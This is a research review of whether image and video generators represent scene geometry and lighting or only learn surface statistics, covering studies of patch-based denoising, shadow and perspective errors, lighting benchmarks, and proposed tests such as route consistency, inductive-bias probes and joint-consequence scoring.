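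To test the theory, the researchers measured how large a neighbourhood trained networks use at each noise level, set the theory's patch size to match, and generated images with both the theory and the network from the same starting noise. On digits, clothes, small photographs and faces, the theory typically accounted for 89% to 96% of the variation in the network's pixels, depending on the dataset and network design. For faces made by a U-Net, they had to restrict each patch to matching training patches from the same position, because the network had learned where eyes and mouths belong.

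The theory also reproduces the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. Late in generation, the neighbourhood is less than about five pixels wide, so part of the picture can turn into a leg without information about how many legs there already are.

This is a clear counterexample to the idea that producing new pictures requires a scene model. But the pictures are only about 32 pixels wide, and these networks have no attention layers and take no prompts. When Kamb and Ganguli tested the theory on a U-Net with attention, the figure fell to 77%, against 48% for a theory in which the network only memorises. In the largest group of pictures, the network seemed to form a coherent object out of the predicted mosaic, often separating it from a smoother background.

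Attention may contribute more than the missing 23%, because two pictures can have similar colours in similar places even if only one shows a recognisable horse. Chen and colleagues' probes also recovered depth less well from Stable Diffusion's convolutional layers, except where one filter covered much of the picture. Modern generators rely heavily on the connections that the patch theory leaves out.

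### Where do local patches stop being enough?

Later research suggests that the restriction to small neighbourhoods comes partly from the photographs. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) describes work by Lukoianov and colleagues on the Wiener filter, the best linear denoiser, which depends only on how strongly pairs of pixels vary together. This filter mostly uses nearby pixels for natural photographs, but it also uses distant ones for faces in a fixed position. Trained networks show the same pattern, and imperceptible changes to the training pictures altered which pixels they relied on. Much of a denoiser's behaviour may therefore follow from simple surface statistics.

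These statistics aren't a complete explanation either. *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026) reports that local convolutional denoisers can also copy training pictures or produce heavy blur, depending on their design. But *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (2026) notes that diffusion models often turn the same noise into nearly identical pictures, even when they have different designs or were trained on different parts of a dataset. Successful generators thus seem to learn much the same thing from the same kind of data. That shared knowledge could be of scenes, surface statistics or both.

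Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakdown of Local Denoising as Semantic Speciation*, examine when a denoiser needs to see the whole picture. They divide a picture into a small patch $A$, a surrounding ring $B$ and the remainder $C$, and measure how much $C$ reveals about $A$ beyond what $B$ already does:

$$I(A; C \mid B) = I(A; B, C) - I(A; B)$$

If the ring around a patch provides 5 bits of information about the patch, and the ring and the rest of the image together provide 5.2, then the rest of the image adds 0.2 bits. When this added information is close to zero, a local denoiser can do almost as well as one that uses the whole image.

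In an example from Liu and colleagues, stripes in one corner of a picture make stripes in another more likely because both depend on whether the animal is a zebra or a leopard. They prove that if the kind of thing depicted explains a fixed share of such long-range dependence, local denoising can fail only while what the picture depicts is being settled. In earlier experiments on two diffusion transformers, DiT-XL and Stable Diffusion 3, the period when local denoising failed nearly coincided with the period when the content was settled. In Stable Diffusion 3, supplying a description also reduced the average difference between predictions made with and without distant parts of the picture.

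So local patches may be enough for much of the process but not for the stage that determines the content. These results don't show that the generator represents geometric variables, since species isn't one. But the sun's direction connects distant shadows just as species connects distant stripes. A network that can pass information across the whole picture would lower its loss by representing that direction, if the shadows account for enough of the loss.

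### Errors in perspective and shadow

If generators had to model geometry to produce convincing photographs, convincing pictures should have correct geometry. Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*, using 525,000 real photographs of rooms and streets and as many pictures generated from matching captions. They first trained an ordinary classifier to recognise generated pictures from their pixels. They then concentrated on the pictures it classified wrongly or with low confidence, so that odd textures would not reveal which ones were generated.

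Three other classifiers never saw the pixels. One received only the outlines of objects and their shadows. Another received the line segments in the picture, and the last received a perspective field, a map of how each part of the picture is oriented relative to the horizon and vanishing points. (A vanishing point is where lines that are parallel in the scene, such as the edges of a straight road, meet in the picture.)

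On indoor pictures where the pixel classifier was unsure, it scored 0.51 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), while the line classifier scored 0.82. Outdoors, the perspective classifier scored 0.84. Sarkar and colleagues trained these classifiers on pictures from one generator, Kandinsky 3, but they also recognised pictures from Stable Diffusion XL, PixArt-α, DALL-E 3 and Adobe Firefly. They failed on DeepFloyd IF until the researchers trained them on its pictures, so generators don't all make the same errors.

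The classifiers may also have learned differences that aren't errors. If a generator tends to produce symmetrical rooms seen from the front, its lines will differ from those in ordinary photographs even when each picture is geometrically possible. Matching captions don't control for camera position. Sarkar and colleagues found that simple statistical differences of this sort identify generated pictures better than chance, though not as well as the trained classifiers. Maps of the areas that most influenced the classifiers also highlighted mismatched shadows and distorted walls. The generators very probably made geometric errors, but the classifiers' scores don't show how many pictures contained one.

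There is little evidence on vanishing points in newer generators. *ControlVP* (2025) reports that parallel lines still fail to converge correctly, but its examples come from Stable Diffusion XL, Kandinsky 3 and PixArt, the same generation of models. PetaPixel's *Three Ways to Spot a Fake, AI-Generated ‘Photo’* (2025) reports that the forensics expert Hany Farid uses vanishing points and shadows to identify fakes. It shows a generated picture with no coherent vanishing point, but one picture isn't enough to establish how common the error is.

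### How well do newer generators handle light?

In *Shedding Light*, Giroux, Hilliard and colleagues (2026) tested how image generators handle light, using photographs of rooms that contained a real grey sphere. They covered the sphere with a flat grey circle, asked 16 generators to paint a shaded sphere there, and compared the direction of the light on the painted and real spheres.

The median error ranged from 11 degrees for FLUX.1 Fill to 35 degrees for Stable Diffusion 3.5. Newer and larger models were not consistently better, and Nano Banana 2, a closed model, did slightly worse than the best open models. With the three weakest models excluded, the typical error was about 12 degrees for light from the front but 42 degrees for light from above and behind. The generators tended to move the light towards the front, as if defaulting to a common arrangement.

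Most of the models varied the lighting direction across the room instead of copying a single one. Each photograph had room for two spheres, and light from a nearby lamp reaches them from different directions. For 12 of the 16 models, the median error in the difference between these directions was 5 degrees or less. Giroux and colleagues take this as evidence that most of the models do more than match the colours next to the sphere.

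In *Do Image Editing Models Understand Lighting?*, Küchler, Feiden and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 pairs of indoor photographs, each showing the same view with a lamp on and off, and asked editing models to switch the lamp on or off. They divided each pixel's brightness after the change by its brightness before, then compared the resulting map with the one from the real pair. They ignored differences in the lamp's overall strength and colour and in the camera's exposure.

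| Editing model | Error, lamp switched on | Error, lamp switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.813 | 0.769 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 0.882 | 0.871 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 1.239 | 0.982 |
| FLUX.2 Max | 1.571 | 1.303 |
| FLUX.2 [dev] | 1.747 | 2.136 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 2.336 | 1.887 |

On this scale, half the pixels in the real map lie within 1 of the middle value, so even 0.8 is a noticeable error. The figures also leave out each model's worst 20% of pictures, to avoid counting misunderstood instructions. Küchler and colleagues nevertheless describe the best results as remarkably close to real physics. Nano Banana 2 added a shadow for a dove in flight. All the models did worse in areas that received less light from the lamp, where errors may build up over longer light paths.

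GPT Image 1.5 came last here, although it led most categories in the 900-edit test, where a language model judged the pictures. Küchler and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to choose between real photographs and edited ones, and it picked the real photograph over Nano Banana Pro's version only 48.6% of the time. People are not very sensitive to lighting errors either. Giroux and colleagues cite studies of real scenes in which observers began to notice wrong light directions when they were off by around 30 to 40 degrees. Training a generator to please such judges does little to make it more accurate than they can detect.

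Learning to produce photographs may still reward some knowledge of light, even if it doesn't require an accurate model of it. *Where Did the Light Come From?* (2026) tested 19 open vision-language models and several closed ones on shadows in real photographs. The models could usually identify the direction of a visible shadow, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than chance at judging whether a shadow was physically consistent, and it did far worse than people. The paper argues that image generators already have the knowledge these models lack.

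### Which version of the claim survives?

A generator can produce good photographs without modelling the three-dimensional world. It can return stored photographs or assemble new ones from patches without using scene variables, and people accept pictures with the wrong lighting. Requiring the generator to assign high probability to new photographs rules out simple storage, but the generator can still make geometric errors that add few bits to its log loss.

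A more limited claim is plausible. Training rewards a generator for representing whatever connects distant parts of a photograph, and geometry and light are often the most compact way to do so. A network is more likely to learn them if it can pass information across the whole picture, has been trained on varied scenes, and saves enough bits by learning them to make it worthwhile. Its knowledge should then be uneven. Broad layout and relative depth affect many pixels, so training should favour them over the exact position of a vanishing point or the back of an object that photographs rarely show. A generator could therefore place a bakery correctly behind a car but draw their shadows as if the sun were in a different position for each.

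## Which tests would tell a world model from learned surface statistics?

A dark band under a generated car fits both a world model and learned surface statistics. A test can separate the two accounts only if they predict different results. The researcher also has to rule out other explanations for a result that favours a world model.

| Test | With a scene model | With surface statistics only | Control |
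|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the internal depths of two overlapping objects | the other object is now in front, and its hidden part appears | outlines shift or nothing changes | the same pattern painted along a random direction |
| Reach one scene by two series of edits, then make the same further change | same result both times | result depends on the route | repeat one route with new starting noise |
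| Take two scenes that look alike but differ in one variable, then make a change that exposes it | results differ as geometry requires | results are similar | confirm with a renderer that the change exposes the difference |
| Teach a new label from a few pictures | label follows the arrangement of objects | label follows colour and texture | a copy with random weights, and a program that receives the true arrangement |
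| Change one depth variable and score everything that depends on it | consequences are mostly right together | each is right or wrong separately | matched scenes and random-direction edits |
| Move a lamp in small steps | shadow follows at every step | shadow stays near a common angle or jumps | rendered pictures of the same steps |
| Ask for a newly arranged room from another side | visible objects are in the right places | a plausible but wrong arrangement | score only what the input pictures show |
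| Train on rendered scenes with an exact rule | rule holds for values left out of training | only its rough form holds | run the measuring program on the training pictures, and search for copies |

### Two routes to the same place

The language model that gave nearly perfect Manhattan directions comes from *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which first shows why checking a model's next step isn't enough. In a game of Connect 4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, played until the grid is full, a program could ignore the board and pick columns at random. Its next move would still be legal in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. Two different positions can allow the same moves for a long time, until a column fills up in one but not the other, so a good test has to continue to that point.

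The researchers trained transformers on turn-by-turn taxi directions. The state is the current intersection and the destination. The model "allows" a continuation if it gives every turn a probability above 1%. To test *compression*, they take two routes to the same state and check whether the model allows the same continuations after both. To test *distinction*, they take routes to different states and check whether the model finds the continuations that are legal from only one.

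| Routes in training | Next turn is legal | Probe reads the intersection | Compression | Distinction (share found) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with varied street lengths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A linear probe could therefore read the location in over 90% of cases from models that mostly failed to treat the same location consistently. This failure explains the models' trouble with detours. When the researchers replaced about 1% of each model's turns with random legal ones, the shortest-path model's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%, and at 10% it fell to 8%. The random-walk model stayed at 99% or above at both rates.

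Vafa and colleagues tested whether the models had the right map and only made occasional errors. They took directions from the true map, added errors at the random-walk model's rate, and reconstructed one street map from these directions and another from the model's. The map from the corrupted true directions was much closer to Manhattan than the model's map, which needed streets with physically impossible orientations.

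### What is a state when the output is a picture?

For a picture, the state would be the set of scene variables, such as the objects' shapes and positions, the lights and the camera, that determine how the scene responds to further changes. Two scenes differ in state if the same change could give different results. For example, when two squares don't overlap in the image, the picture looks the same whichever square is nearer. The two depth orders are still different states, because sliding one square across the other would give different images.

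Researchers have tried a version of the test with prompts, although a prompt rarely specifies a single state. *MetaLogic* (2025) generates pictures from pairs of logically equivalent prompts and counts inconsistencies between the pictures as errors. *Evaluating Semantic Variation in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) covers both halves of the test by comparing a sentence with one rewording that changes its meaning and another that keeps it. For "a cat chasing a mouse", these could be "a mouse chasing a cat" and "a mouse being chased by a cat".

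One score measures how strongly the pictures respond to a change in the prompt's meaning, minus how strongly they respond to a harmless rewording. The best of 13 generators scored about 0.2 out of 1, and relations between objects scored only 0.07. Ordinary scores for how well a picture matches its prompt were between 0.6 and 0.8, so they hid most of the problem. But these generators are from 2024 or earlier, and a generator that represents space well could still score low if the part that processes the text confuses who is chasing whom.

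Editing models allow a cleaner test because the researcher can supply the scene as a picture, such as a rendered room with a mug, a book and a lamp. On one route, the editor moves the mug 20 centimetres left and then the book 10 centimetres back. On the other, it makes the same moves in the opposite order. Both routes should lead to the same room. The researcher then lowers the lamp in both results and compares where the mug's shadow ends. If repeating one route with new noise moves the shadow's end by 2 centimetres on average, a 9-centimetre difference between routes would count as a failure, but a 2-centimetre difference would not.

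To test whether the generator distinguishes scenes that look alike, a researcher could use a small mug near the camera in one scene and a large mug further away in another, with both covering the same part of the frame. Moving the camera sideways should shift the near mug more in the image. The input has to contain evidence of the mug's distance, perhaps in a second photograph, because otherwise even a perfect scene model would have no basis for predicting the correct shift.

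Vafa and colleagues developed their scores for worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules, and they only suspect that the ideas extend further. Positions in a room vary continuously, so the researcher has to decide in advance how close two results must be to count as the same.

### Teaching the model something new

A few examples of a new task are compatible with many rules, and the rule a model settles on depends on which inputs it treats as similar. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, turn this into a test called an inductive-bias probe. (Unlike the probes in earlier sections, it involves retraining the model.)

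For Othello, they gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned a model on 100 labelled move sequences. They did this with 100 sets of examples, starting from the original model each time, and compared the predictions for other sequences. No label is correct for a board that the examples left out, but two sequences that lead to the same board should receive the same label. If $\phi(x)$ is the board after moves $x$, and $\hat m_D(x)$ is the prediction after tuning on examples $D$, the two scores are

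$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \,\big|\, \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big)$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \,\big|\, \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big)$$

R-IB measures whether the model gives the same output for inputs that share a state, and D-IB measures whether it gives different outputs for inputs with different states. A model that always answers 0 gets a perfect R-IB but fails on D-IB. On both rescaled scores, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

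The move the Othello transformer rated most likely was legal about 90% of the time. But the transformer scored 0.70 for respecting the board and 0.62 for distinguishing boards, while a copy that started from random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict moves had not made this transformer more likely to generalise by the board.

In a second experiment, a transformer trained on 10 million simulated sequences predicted planetary orbits almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. The researchers then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of gravity and searched for a formula that described its predictions, but they found a different, nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. A program given the true masses and positions recovered Newton's law, so the task was feasible.

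In ordinary Othello game records, two sequences that reach the same board almost always contain the same moves in a different order, so a model could pass a test built from them just by recognising reorderings. Vafa and colleagues therefore built their test from reorderings of a single set of opening moves, where recognising a reordering doesn't help.

An image version of the test could use an image-editing model and 50 arrangements of a mug, a book and a lamp. The researcher would render each arrangement ten times, varying the colours, textures and camera position, and give each arrangement one of two labels at random. They would then tune the editor on 100 of the 500 pictures to add a red or green border according to the label, and repeat the process with new labels. The editor should give two held-out pictures of the same arrangement the same border, even if they share few colours. The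 camera has to move because the editor could otherwise match flat outlines without using depth. Stable Diffusion would probably do badly on this test, because its activations match parts of objects badly across large changes of viewpoint.

A low score would not prove that the scene is absent from the network, since tuning on 100 examples may not use all the information that is there. The researcher must also specify the states in advance, which Vafa and colleagues name as a limitation. If a generator doesn't generalise by the description of the scene being tested, the test can show this but can't identify the description the generator does use.

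### Do the consequences come together?

Suppose a researcher finds an internal variable that seems to store a mug's distance. In 200 scenes, the researcher changes it from one metre to two, keeping the prompt and starting noise the same. A candle 1.8 metres away should now hide part of the mug. The mug should appear half as wide, and it should be as sharp as other objects at two metres. Its shadow should fall where the mug now stands, and its base should meet the table higher in the frame. The researcher scores all five effects.

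Suppose an image generator is tested on 200 scenes and gets each of five features right in 70% of them. If it produces the features through five independent learned patterns, all five will be right in about $0.7^5 \approx 17\%$ of scenes, or 34 of 200, and the count will usually fall between 23 and 44. If all five features follow from one stored scene, they are right or wrong together, and the joint rate could approach 70%, or 140 of 200. The five separate scores are the same in both cases, so a benchmark that reports only averages can't distinguish the two cases.

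A high joint count can also come from differences in difficulty between scenes. If half the scenes are easy, with each consequence right 90% of the time, and half are hard, with each right 50% of the time, the average is still 70%. But the expected joint count rises to 62, even though the habits remain independent within each scene.

| What happens inside | Each consequence right | All five right, of 200 |
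|---|---|---|
| Independent habits, equally difficult scenes | 70% | 34 |
| Independent habits, half the scenes easy and half hard | 70% | 62 |
| Independent habits, 140 scenes trivial and 60 hopeless | 70% | 140 |
| One stored scene, changed correctly in 140 scenes | 70% | 140 |
| Stored scene works in 80 scenes, habits are right half the time in the rest | 70% | 84 |

Matched scenes deal with this problem. The researcher renders groups of scenes with the same objects, textures and lighting, varying only small details such as the mug's starting position. Within each group, the researcher multiplies the five success rates to get the joint rate expected if the successes are independent. In the half-easy example, this gives 59 successes among the easy scenes and 3 among the hard ones, which accounts for all 62. Only an excess over the matched prediction would count as evidence for a shared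 cause.

This test also needs random-direction edits, because any disturbance at that place might make the generator redraw the mug as a typical background object, small, blurred and high in the frame.

A generator's errors can also be evidence of a world model if they all imply the same wrong distance. Suppose a mug on a flat table should move from 1 metre to 2 metres from the camera, which would put it behind a candle at 1.8 metres. The mug's width in the image and the distance of its base below the horizon are both inversely proportional to its distance from the camera, so both should fall to 50% of their old values. If the width falls only to 57%, it implies a distance of 1.75 metres. If the generator uses a single stored distance, the base should also be where it would be at 1.75 metres, and the mug should still be in front of the candle. The difficulty of the task could explain why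 the generator makes errors, but not why they all imply the same wrong distance. Agreement between the mug's width and the position of its base would be weak evidence on its own, because the two are also correlated in ordinary photographs. Agreement with occlusion as well would be much stronger evidence.

### Worlds with known variables

With photographs, we rarely know all the scene variables or what the training data left out. Researchers can avoid both problems by rendering their own world and training a small generator on it. Han, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Can Diffusion Models Learn Hidden Inter-Feature Rules Behind Images?*, did this with simple pictures of a sun, a pole and the pole's shadow. In every training picture, the sun, the top of the pole and the end of the shadow lie on a straight line:

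$$l_1 h_2 = l_2 h_1$$

Here $l_1$ is the sun's horizontal distance from the pole, $h_1$ is its height above the pole's top, $h_2$ is the pole's height and $l_2$ is the shadow's length. If the sun is 10 pixels to the side of the pole and 5 pixels above its top, a 4-pixel pole should cast an 8-pixel shadow.

Han and colleagues trained a diffusion model on 4,000 such pictures and generated 2,000 new ones. About 30% lacked one of the required parts. Among the rest, only one had the sun and the shadow on the same side of the pole. The exact rule held much less well, with an $R^2$ of 0.85, and only ten pictures came within 1% of the correct ratio. These didn't appear to be copies of training pictures. In three other tasks involving the sizes and positions of rectangles, circles and squares, $R^2$ was between 0.57 and 0.83.

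The rough rule doesn't separate the two accounts, because a model of surface statistics would also learn that the shadow is opposite the sun, as it is in every training picture. The exact rule separates them better. The 1% criterion is very strict for pictures only 32 pixels wide, where a one-pixel error changes an 8-pixel shadow by 12.5%. But the measuring program recovered the rule almost perfectly from the training pictures, so the program didn't cause the errors. The general conclusion was the same with larger datasets, pictures 64 pixels wide and diffusion transformers.

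Han and colleagues also prove that a simple network trained to remove noise keeps a constant error on a rule of this kind. The proof is limited because the network processes each patch of the picture separately, so it can't compare the sun's patch with the shadow's, whereas attention layers can.

Training a model from scratch shows what a given design learns from given data, but not what a large generator has learned from billions of captioned photographs. A small model may fail because it is small, or succeed because the world it is trained on is unusually orderly. The results also depend on the kind of data. In the taxi study, the model trained on random walks did much better than those trained on shortest paths, and an Othello model trained on synthetic games recovered far more of the board's structure than one trained on championship games. Likewise, training on rendered scenes with randomly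 placed objects may be more likely to produce a scene model than training on photographs, because photographers repeat the same few arrangements.

Researchers can also use small generators to check the tests. They can build one that draws pictures from explicit scene variables and another that assembles pictures from patches of training images. A test that fails to tell these two apart isn't ready to use on GPT Image or FLUX.

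### When both accounts are partly right

Many generators may pass some of these tests and fail others, and the pattern can show what they have learned instead of a full scene. *Motion Without State* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine video generators by giving them a first frame with a ball on a track and varying the track's shape. In each video, the ball's speed followed the dips and rises, which looks like physics. But a ball that starts from rest can't roll over a barrier higher than its starting point, and the generated balls cleared 43 of 49 such barriers. Their speed depended on the recent slope and very little on the energy they should have had.

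The researchers also tested whether generators might follow consistent but incorrect physics. For six generators, they estimated how bouncy and rough the surfaces were from videos with a single bounce, then used the estimates to predict videos with three. This improved the predictions for only one generator. As a check, they applied the method to simulated balls with the wrong bounciness, and it recovered the value used in the simulation. Tests of still pictures should also allow for consistent errors. If all the shadows in a picture match a single sun in the wrong position, the generator may have a consistent scene that differs from the one requested.

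The Othello models suggest another kind of partial success. After further training to reconstruct the board, they often got some squares wrong, but the incorrect board allowed the same legal moves as the true one. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the models often recover just enough of the board to work out the legal moves. An image generator might similarly store depth order only where objects overlap. It would then pass a test that swaps two overlapping objects but fail one that slides two separate objects together.

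Information can also be present without controlling the output. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) looks for physical quantities inside video diffusion transformers and concludes that the networks construct this information during denoising. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) warns that mixing fresh noise into a finished video can produce a state the generator would never have passed through. This happens because a sampler that adds no randomness produces each video from one particular starting noise. Tests that add noise to photographs have the same weakness. Running the sampler backwards reduces it.

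An intervention can show where a partial scene model operates. In the last row of the joint-consequence table, the stored scene works in 80 scenes and habits produce the pictures for the other 120. Removing the depth variable should sharply reduce joint success in the 80 and leave the 120 nearly unchanged. If those 80 scenes were easy and the generator didn't use the variable, removing it should make little difference anywhere. The researcher could then look for what the 80 have in common, such as objects standing on a visible floor, and test the generator on new scenes with and without that feature.
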